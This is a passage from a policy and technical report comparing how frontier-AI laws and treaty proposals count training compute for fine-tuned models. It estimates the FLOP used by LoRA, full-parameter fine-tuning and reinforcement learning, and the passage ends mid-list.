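Grok-3 was trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the threshold. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish its weights in about six months. Once the weights of such a model are public, anyone can fine-tune it.

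The dispute could also affect models whose weights stay private. If the owner of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP lets customers fine-tune it on the owner's servers, a customer has arguably "initiated the training" of the new version. That might make the customer a frontier developer on the cumulative reading, while on the narrower reading the customer would again be far below the threshold.

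### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original version of New York's frontier AI law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a stronger one. The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

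The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word. They include the same condition about the computing power "the person has used", so the dispute about fine-tuners also applies in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a copy of the law checked in November 2026, still lists January 2027 as the start date.

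New York's law differs more in how the state will run it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large frontier developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and help pay for it. The act exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI models. It also has a section on rulemaking authority, so the state may be able to clarify the act's definitions without new legislation. As in California, only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking the transparency rules. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

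When New York removed the distillation rule, it also gave up a way to count a teacher model's compute toward a student model that reuses none of the teacher's weights. A student trained on a teacher's answers can reach similar capabilities with much less training compute. Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's total, although tracing it would be difficult. Neither state's definition mentions the teacher's compute, and it would be hard to count a separate model's training as part of the student's "original training run".

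### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on companies responsible for AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. The system must also meet the decree's conditions on technical level and risk. The companies must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

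Korea's threshold applies to the compute behind the system, with no separate condition on how much a particular company used. The most natural reading is that this includes the compute behind reused weights. That would put Korea closer to the cumulative approach than California is, but the extra conditions could still exclude a small adaptation with little effect on risk.

### A federal bill in the United States

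In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would replace parts of these state laws. Like California's law, it sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model with enough compute to meet the threshold, and it omits California's phrase "has used, or intends to use".

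That strengthens the cumulative reading. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, describes a frontier developer simply as any entity that has trained or started to train such a model. A company that fine-tuned a model already above the threshold would fit this description. The wording is still somewhat ambiguous, since "using" could refer to the compute the entity itself used.

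The bill would apply its heavier duties only to companies with enough revenue and AI spending. A frontier developer would count as large if it had revenues above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Its duties would include an annual independent audit. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and it would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

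This works much like Curl's middle course but replaces "substantial" with a dollar threshold. A company like Airbnb would have the heavier duties only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The definition of that spending includes fine-tuning, so a company that specialised in adapting other developers' models could eventually reach the threshold. Smaller frontier developers would still have to publish transparency reports. The sponsors' summary describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking these rules, and does not restrict them to large developers.

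The bill would also place some of the responsibility for later fine-tuning on the developer that makes it possible. If a developer enables a new way to fine-tune its model or releases the weights, and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the bill treats this as a substantial modification. The developer would then have to publish a new transparency report.

But the drafting is untidy, because the rule for counting compute also refers to "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a change in how a developer deploys a model. Publishing weights is such a change, yet it uses no training compute. The bill would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications, which could resolve this. The official could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

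The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's summary lists the state laws the bill targets as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed no further action.

### Earlier American rules

California considered a clearer rule for fine-tuners in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million on compute. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

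Later amendments added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, this made the fine-tuner responsible for an expensive fine-tune, while the original developer remained responsible for cheaper ones.

The compute test was probably harder to meet than the cost test. A chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, running at 30% utilisation, would need about 28 million hours to perform 3 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, this would cost about $56 million, well above the $10 million threshold.

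SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was a fixed amount of compute, so it was a smaller percentage of the original training compute for larger models. It was 30% for a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP, close to the EU's one-third, but would have been about 7% for a model trained with as much compute as Grok-3. A fixed threshold did let fine-tuners apply the compute test without knowing exactly how much compute the original developer used. SB 53 has neither the separate fine-tuning threshold nor the rule that made the original developer responsible for smaller fine-tunes.

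President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order didn't specify how to count compute that an earlier developer had used to train a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that included fine-tuning in its definition of training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

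Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order still showed that a government could run a compute-based reporting system. He adds that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to deceive the government.

In its last days the Biden administration also issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. The restrictions on weights began at 10^26 operations but did not apply to models whose weights the developer had published. A company that fine-tuned an open-weight model and published the result would therefore have been exempt, however much compute it used. No open-weight model was known to be above the threshold at the time, so closed fine-tunes of such models caused no immediate dispute. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced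 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Treaty proposals that cap post-training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also limit post-training, which means further training after pretraining, to 10^23 FLOP. Countries would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance.

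A separate limit for fine-tuning makes sense because many models were already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A cumulative limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid even the smallest fine-tune of these models, while applying the same limit only to added compute would let anyone improve them with another 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft allows some further training, but much less than that.

A post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow full-parameter training of Llama 3.1 405B on about 41 billion tokens, or of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model on about 2 trillion. The Apertus 1.5 project used 4 trillion tokens, or 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would have exceeded the limit if inspectors had classified the work as post-training. The Swiss team called most of it continued pretraining. A treaty would need to define post-training precisely, or developers could avoid the lower limit by renaming a training stage.

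With the same chip and utilisation as before, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so it would take about 3,900 chip-days to reach the post-training limit. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach MIRI's two limits.

| Number of chips | Time to 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (limit for any run) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 months | 6.7 years |
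| 100 | 39 days | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 39 days |

MIRI's draft would bring any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s under international monitoring. This protects the general limit fairly well, since a smaller cluster would take years to reach it. The post-training limit is less secure, because 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would reach it in about five months, and lower-precision arithmetic could halve that time. Several unregistered clusters working together could reach it in weeks.

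Executive Order 14110 covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips of this kind. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's post-training limit would have to find clusters thousands of times smaller.

Power measurements are of limited help at this scale. Ansari reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A hundred modern chips would draw a similar amount, but 16 would draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Power measurements also don't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would produce false alarms.

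Cloud companies' records are more useful. They already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so a provider could issue a warning when a customer approaches 3,900 chip-days. But a customer can divide the work among several providers or buy its own chips. Software can also look for patterns typical of training. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests assumed that users cooperate, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on users who disguise their work.

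Even a complete record of chip use would not always show whether a run was legal under MIRI's draft. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal if it trained a new model from scratch and the country reported it, but illegal if it post-trained an existing model. The chips would do almost the same calculations in both cases, so inspectors would have to establish where the starting weights came from. They might check early saved versions of the model, since a new model makes much larger errors at first than one that has already been pretrained. Developers would have to keep those versions and let inspectors examine them.

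Reinforcement learning creates another difficulty because generating rollouts looks much like answering customers' questions. A company could claim that its chips were only running a finished model, so inspectors would need to know whether the outputs later went into training.

Counters built into the chips could make the totals more reliable. H100s already have counters that track operations, but users can access them through the chip's software, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even these would not show whether the operations were for pretraining, post-training or ordinary use. Cryptographic proofs of training could help, but Ansari ranks them among the least mature methods.

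Existing laws avoid these problems by relying on developers to report their own compute. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check the figures or find undisclosed runs. Self-reporting may be acceptable for a law that requires large companies to publish safety plans, but a treaty between rivals could not rely on it.

The table below compares the rules as of December 2026.

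| Rule | Number (FLOP) | Whose compute counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Everyone's, including the compute behind reused weights | In force |
| EU guidelines, modifier becomes provider | One third of the base model's compute | The modifier's only | In use, non-binding |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | For the model, everyone's; for the developer, disputed | In force |
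| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same wording and dispute as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus conditions on technology and risk | Cumulative; probably includes reused weights | In force |
| US FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Probably everyone's | In committee when last listed, September 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | 10^26 for a model; 3 × 10^25 for a fine-tune | For the fine-tuning threshold, the fine-tuner's only | Vetoed in 2024 |
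| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Not specified for reused weights | Revoked in 2025 |
| US AI diffusion rule | 10^26 | The model's total; published weights exempt | Rescission announced in 2025, not enforced |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 for any run; 10^23 for post-training | For post-training, only the added compute | Proposal |

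## How much compute do adapter and full-parameter fine-tunes use?

An ordinary fine-tune uses less than 1% of even the lowest EU compute threshold. The amount depends on the number of active parameters and tokens, and on the training method. Full-parameter fine-tuning takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and adapter fine-tuning with LoRA takes about 4.

### The cost of one token

Of the 6 FLOP per weight, the forward pass uses 2 and the backward pass uses 4. In the backward pass, 2 FLOP go to the gradient with respect to the activations (how the error depends on a layer's input) and 2 to the gradient with respect to the weights. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, derives the same breakdown.

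Most of a layer's weights are in matrices, which are grids of numbers. With LoRA, the developer leaves the original matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Only the weights in the thin matrices change during training. This removes the need to compute weight gradients for the original matrix, but activation gradients are still necessary because the error signal must pass back through the fixed layers to reach the adapters in earlier ones. In the table, P is the number of active parameters in the base model and A is the number of active adapter parameters.

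| Calculation | Full-parameter (FLOP per token) | LoRA (FLOP per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2P | 2P |
| Gradients with respect to activations | 2P | 2P |
| Gradients with respect to the base model's weights | 2P | 0 |
| All work on the adapter | 0 | 6A |
| Total | 6P | 4P + 6A |

LoRA's cost as a share of full-parameter training is therefore

(4P + 6A) / 6P = 2/3 + A/P

The adapter's size depends on its rank, which is the width of the thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. At this rank, LoRA takes 67% of the compute of full-parameter training. At rank 256 it takes 79%, and at about rank 680 the saving disappears.

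Adapters add little compute to mixture-of-experts models too, because each token uses only the adapters on its active experts. *DR-LoRA* (2026) found that rank-32 adapters added 3% to the forward-pass FLOP of one such model.

Putting only the adapter's parameters into the formula 6 × P × D underestimates the compute, by a factor of almost 90 in the rank-16 example. The developer trains less than 1% of the weights but still has to run every token forward and backward through the whole model. All of this compute contributes to the adapter's updates, so it should count under the EU guidelines.

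A developer can save more compute by training only the later layers, since the backward pass can stop at the earliest layer being trained. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B, using a method that updates selected weights without adapters. Training the upper three quarters of the layers took 5 hours 16 minutes, versus 7 hours 17 minutes for LoRA on all layers, and gave almost the same score on a test of general knowledge (52.0% versus 52.2% for LoRA). Training only the upper half took 4 hours 19 minutes, but the score fell to 47.1%, not far above the untuned model's 45.9%.

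### LoRA mainly saves memory

A chip used for full-parameter training has to hold the model's weights, a gradient for every weight, and the optimiser state, which consists of running averages used to set the size of each update. Developers often store some of the gradients and optimiser state at higher precision than the weights. With LoRA, the chip has to hold gradients and optimiser state only for the adapter.

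*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a test on LLaMA2-7B in which full-parameter training needed about 60 GB of memory and LoRA needed about 23 GB, which fitted on a single 24 GB gaming card. Most of the difference came from the optimiser state (25 GB) and the gradients (14 GB). For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives at least 560 GB for full-parameter training and 145 GB for LoRA at rank 16. The model's weights take up about 140 GB at two bytes each, so training the adapter adds only about 5 GB.

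This saves roughly three quarters of the memory, compared with a third of the FLOP. It makes fine-tuning possible on much cheaper hardware, but a compute threshold doesn't measure memory. Some developers also compress the fixed weights to fewer bits. That saves more memory without lowering the legal total, because the European Commission counts operations equally at any precision.

Conversely, some operations that developers perform do not have to be counted. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as another forward pass, which raises the compute actually used in full-parameter training from 6P to 8P. The Commission allows providers to leave out this recalculation.

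LoRA often saves less time than its FLOP count suggests. Ko measured three small models on an Nvidia A100 chip and found LoRA slower than full-parameter training in most of the tests. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, one forward and backward pass took about 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full-parameter training. Ko attributes the slowdown to the chip processing the adapter's small matrices in separate, sequential steps. The 2024 survey, by contrast, reports that LoRA was 1.9 times faster.

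O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that adapter and full-parameter fine-tuning took almost the same time. They work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for business customers, and timed both methods on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Full-parameter training used the chips more efficiently, performing about 1.5 times as many operations in that time, but utilisation was still only between single digits and the low teens in per cent. A company that estimated such a job's compute from chip-hours, assuming 30% utilisation, would overstate it by a factor of two or more. Counting parameters and tokens gives a better estimate for small fine-tunes.

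### When LoRA can replace full-parameter training

LoRA's lower compute per token matters only if it learns as much from each token. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture of experts. The researchers compared full-parameter training with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update, for every condition, because a poor choice could have made either method look worse than it is. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full-parameter training.

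The supervised fine-tuning experiments used two public datasets, one on following instructions and one on reasoning, and measured how well each model predicted the text. High-rank adapters improved at almost the same pace as full-parameter training. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner.

The researchers attribute this to limited capacity. Earlier work suggests that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of information per token. By this estimate, the largest adapter they list for Llama 3.1 8B, with 0.7 billion parameters, could store the information in about 1.4 billion tokens. The estimate is only a rough guide because a model can learn from data without memorising it. An adapter that exceeds its capacity also keeps learning, but it learns less from each additional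 token.

LoRA also did worse when the developer put adapters only on the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper recommended. Attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion parameters performed worse than adapters of about the same size on the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size (the number of examples processed between updates) grew, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods worked best with small batches, so this may matter little for small jobs. It could be a bigger problem for large runs, which use large batches to keep many chips busy.

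In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full-parameter training. The researchers argue that each attempt at a problem yields only about one bit of information, roughly whether the answer was right. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which would yield about 320,000 bits, while the model's rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports the same result for a 3-billion-parameter model after 500 training steps.

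Tests on business data gave broadly similar results. In *Practical LoRA Research* (Kirkby and O'Neill, 2025), rank-8 adapters matched full-parameter training on a medical note-taking task with up to 30,000 examples, by which point rank-1 and rank-4 adapters had begun to fall behind. O'Neill and colleagues later compared the two methods under 72 matched conditions. Full-parameter training did at least as well as LoRA in all of them, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement that full-parameter training did.

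LoRA is a weaker substitute for full-parameter training in continued pretraining than in instruction tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises tests by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which rank-16 and rank-64 adapters did worse than full-parameter training on both instruction data and continued pretraining. Rank 256 closed the gap only for instruction data. Developers therefore have the most reason to train all the weights in continued pretraining, the largest kind of adaptation.

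LoRA may also need more training steps to reach the same result. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), rank-8 LoRA needed 95% as much total compute as full-parameter training to teach a small model a reasoning task, and rank-64 LoRA needed 85%. These percentages are approximate because each condition was run only once, but the saving on a whole job may be much less than a third.

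### Typical jobs

Most commercial fine-tunes use little data. The four customer datasets that O'Neill and colleagues studied had 5,000 examples each, or 28 to 116 million tokens. Kirkby and O'Neill's medical examples averaged about 6,000 tokens, and their datasets ranged from 6 to 180 million tokens. In research, *EmbGen* (2026) used 5 or 20 million tokens per run, and its 54 main experiments took about 70 hours in total on a machine with eight A100 chips.

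These totals include the prompts because the model has to process them, even though developers usually train it to predict only the answers. O'Neill and colleagues report the answer tokens separately. In their customer-support dataset, the average example had about 5,500 tokens of input and 170 of answer, so counting only the answers would understate the compute by a factor of more than 30.

Repeated data also counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens is treated as having trained on 10 trillion. Fine-tuners have less reason to repeat their data so often. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes, the models stopped improving at the task and got worse at following general instructions.

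Fine-tuning platforms also limit the size of jobs. In early 2025, Microsoft capped each fine-tuning job on its Azure OpenAI service at 2 billion tokens, counting a token each time the model trained on it. A full-parameter job of that size would need a model with about 2.8 trillion active parameters to reach even the EU's lower fallback threshold.

Continued pretraining uses far more data. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) tests how much extra data helps a coding model by training Qwen2.5-72B on 50, 100 and about 150 billion additional tokens. The largest run took about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) takes a similar approach, and one subset of its training data has 41.9 billion tokens.

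The next table compares four fine-tuning jobs with the legal thresholds. The base models are hypothetical, and each was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Apertus. The compute column shows how much compute each job uses, and the other numbers show how many times larger each threshold is. The fallback thresholds apply when the base model's compute is unknown.

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | One third of the base's compute | Lower fallback (3.3 × 10^22) | Higher fallback (3.3 × 10^24) | 10^25 | 10^26 |
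|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 8 billion parameters, 10 million tokens | 3 × 10^17 | 750,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 31 million | 310 million |
| Full-parameter, 70 billion parameters, 100 million tokens | 4 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 790 | 79,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| Full-parameter, mixture of experts with 32 billion active parameters, 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10^20 | 5,000 | 170 | 17,000 | 52,000 | 520,000 |
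| Continued pretraining, 70 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4 × 10^22 | 50 | 0.8 (exceeded) | 79 | 240 | 2,400 |

At 30% utilisation, one data-centre chip like those in the earlier examples would finish the LoRA job in about 18 minutes and the 100-million-token job in a day and a half. The continued pretraining would take one chip about four and a half years, but a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish it in under two days.

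Developers often repeat a small job many times to find good settings, but even a thousand runs of the LoRA job would use only 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1% of the lower fallback threshold. The Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, and this exclusion would probably cover most of these trial runs.

The last two columns count only the added compute. A cumulative count would also include the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the 70-billion-parameter base model. The continued pretraining would raise that total by less than 1%, leaving it well below 10^25 FLOP.

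### A large supervised fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning can also reach the scale of continued pretraining. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three models that Nous Research made by fine-tuning existing ones with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The dataset had about 19 billion tokens, mostly synthetic, and Nous Research trained each model on 56 billion tokens, roughly three passes through the data.

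The two larger models started from Llama 3.1. By the standard formula, the 70-billion-parameter fine-tune used 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the 405-billion-parameter fine-tune used 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger one took about 16 days on 192 Nvidia B200 chips. It would have exceeded the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty, but it added 0.4% to the estimated compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 1% of the compute that the EU's one-third criterion would require.

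For the 70-billion-parameter model, the choice of estimation method could put the result on either side of a fixed threshold. Teknium and colleagues report 12,864 chip-hours for this model. If each chip has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the formula's total implies a utilisation of about 23%. A company that assumed 30% would estimate 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the lower fallback threshold, while one that assumed 50% would estimate 5.2 × 10^22, well over it. The fallback would not apply to Hermes 4, because Llama's training compute is easy to estimate, but a company modifying a less well-documented base model could face this problem.

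### Converting thresholds into tokens

With full-parameter training, a modifier meets the one-third criterion by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, whatever the model's size. LoRA costs less per token and therefore allows more of them. If the original developer used D tokens and the modifier trains a small adapter on M tokens, the modification's share of the original compute is

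(4 × P × M) / (6 × P × D) = (2/3) × (M / D)

This exceeds one third when M is more than half of D. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens with full-parameter training or 7.5 trillion with LoRA. A large adapter lowers the LoRA figure somewhat, to about 6.6 trillion for the 0.7-billion-parameter adapter for Llama 3.1 8B.

No adapter of that size could make good use of so much data. By Thinking Machines' estimate, 6.6 trillion tokens is more than 4,000 times its capacity. A developer could train a series of adapters and merge each into the model before starting the next, but some evidence suggests this would work less well than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA leaves a distinctive pattern in the weights that makes the model forget earlier training.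 The pattern accumulates when developers fine-tune a model several times in a row, and the LoRA models tended to do worse in that setting. Anyone with trillions of tokens would probably choose full-parameter training, so the 5-trillion figure is more realistic.

The token figures leave out the compute used for attention, so they are too high for very long texts. Apertus 1.5's long-sequence stage used 250 billion FLOP per token. At that rate, a modifier would reach a third of the smaller Apertus model's original compute with about 1 trillion tokens rather than 5 trillion.

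LoRA also saves a smaller share of compute on such long sequences, because attention multiplies activations by other activations, and the backward pass has to compute gradients for both even when the original weights are frozen. If attention accounts for all the compute above the usual 48 billion FLOP per token, LoRA would save only about 6%.

To reach a fixed threshold, full-parameter training needs a number of tokens equal to the threshold divided by 6P. The table gives the results for added compute alone. With a small LoRA adapter, all the figures would be about 1.5 times as high.

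| Active parameters | One third of a base trained on 15 trillion tokens | Lower fallback (3.3 × 10^22) | Higher fallback (3.3 × 10^24) | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5 trillion | 690 billion | 69 trillion | 210 trillion | 2,100 trillion |
| 32 billion | 5 trillion | 170 billion | 17 trillion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
| 70 billion | 5 trillion | 79 billion | 7.9 trillion | 24 trillion | 240 trillion |
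| 405 billion | 5 trillion | 14 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |

Of these thresholds, only the lower fallback is within reach of the jobs documented above. The 100-billion-token job on a 70-billion-parameter model exceeds it while using 0.7% of the base model's compute. If the modifier could estimate the base model's compute, the job would have to be 50 times larger to meet the one-third criterion. Using LoRA, the 100-billion-token job would take 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the fallback. Whether the company became a provider could then depend on its training method, even if it used the same data and produced a similar model.

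## How much compute does reinforcement learning use, and how much of it counts?

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes more compute per token than supervised fine-tuning because the model also generates its own training data. A typical run uses 8 to 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token, versus 6 for full-parameter supervised training. Most published runs still use little compute compared with the training of their base models. RL compute is harder to count than supervised training compute because chip-hours can overstate a run's FLOP several times over, and EU guidance doesn't make clear whether some of the compute counts.

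### One step of RL

An RL run repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The model first writes several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. This takes 2P FLOP per token, where P is the number of active parameters. Scoring the rollouts can cost almost nothing: for a mathematics problem, a program only has to compare the final answer with the known one. Next, the training software compares each score with the others for the same prompt:

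advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes tokens more likely if their rollout has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. It takes the usual 6P FLOP per token, or about 4P with LoRA.

Many set-ups need extra forward passes. DeepSeek kept a frozen copy of its model as a reference, penalised the trained model for drifting too far from it, and replaced the copy every 400 steps. Running the rollouts through such a copy adds 2P FLOP per token, and so does running them through a reward model of the same size. The older method PPO also trains a value function, a second network that predicts the score. GRPO avoids this extra compute by using the group's average score instead.

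With k extra scoring passes over T tokens, the compute is

C ≈ (2 + 6 + 2k) × P × T

T includes text that the model reads but does not write, such as the results of an agent's web searches.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Each step uses 50 prompts with 20 rollouts each, and the rollouts average 10,000 tokens. That makes 1,000 rollouts and 10 million tokens per step. The developer trains on every rollout once and uses one reference model. The compute figures below leave out attention and the short prompts.

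| Work | One step (FLOP) | 1,000 steps (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 20% |
| Reference model | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 20% |
| Updating the weights | 4.8 × 10^17 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 60% |
| Total | 8.0 × 10^17 | 8.0 × 10^20 | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same 10 billion tokens would use only the 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP for the updates. In total, the RL run uses about 0.1% of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. The developer would have to continue the run for 300,000 steps to reach a third of that model's original compute.

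### Why chip-hours and FLOP differ

Generation takes a much larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because a chip must produce tokens one after another and read the model's weights from memory again for each one. During an update, it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel.

To generate one token with an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, a chip must read 16 GB of weights from memory. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes almost 5 milliseconds. At peak speed, it could do the arithmetic for that token about 300 times faster. Developers therefore generate many rollouts at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every rollout. But each unfinished rollout also takes up memory, which limits how many fit on a chip, and some chips sit idle while the longest rollouts finish.

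The best public data on this come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. It tested which RL methods keep improving as developers add compute, and combined the best choices into a recipe named ScaleRL. In the standard set-up of 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 (80%) generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights. The set-up used no reference model, so by the formula generation accounts for only 25% of the FLOP if every rollout goes into an update. In that case, if both groups of chips were always busy, each training chip performed about 12 times as many operations as each generating chip.

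This makes the usual 30% utilisation a poor assumption for RL. In most of the smaller runs, about 1,000 steps took about 1,500 chip-hours. Each step had 768 rollouts of at most 16,384 tokens, including the prompt. If every rollout had reached that limit, the compute would have been 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 10^21 with attention, judging by the speeds the Apertus team logged on long sequences. A GB200 peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so utilisation was at most 7 or 8%. Estimating compute from chip-hours at 30% utilisation would give 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is at least four times too high.

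The error can be even larger. For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 chip-hours. At 30% utilisation, that would be 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting tokens gives at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming that the batch size of 2,048 refers to rollouts. They describe it as 2,048 prompts in one passage, but that seems unlikely because the model would then have gone through its 52,000 training problems almost 300 times.

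If an outside company had done this run on the smaller Apertus model, the estimate from chip-hours would be 37% of the original training compute, enough to meet the EU's one-third criterion. The estimate from tokens would be at most 3%.

When developers estimate compute from chip-hours, the European Commission requires them to use the utilisation they achieved or expect to achieve. It also lets them calculate each period separately when the number of chips changes. It makes sense to split the calculation for RL in a similar way, with separate utilisation figures for the chips that generate outputs and the chips that train the model.

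### What the EU counts

For GPAI models without systemic risk, the Commission's definition of training compute covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The cumulative count used for the 10^25 FLOP test is broader.

The European Commission's count of training compute includes the forward passes used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. It also includes the compute used to generate data that the developer then discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them all to find those 10. RL rollouts fit the description of synthetic training data well, since they are text that a model generates and then trains on.

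RL developers discard many rollouts. If the attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues dropped such groups from the updates and got better final results.

Some of the other compute in an RL project does not have to be counted:

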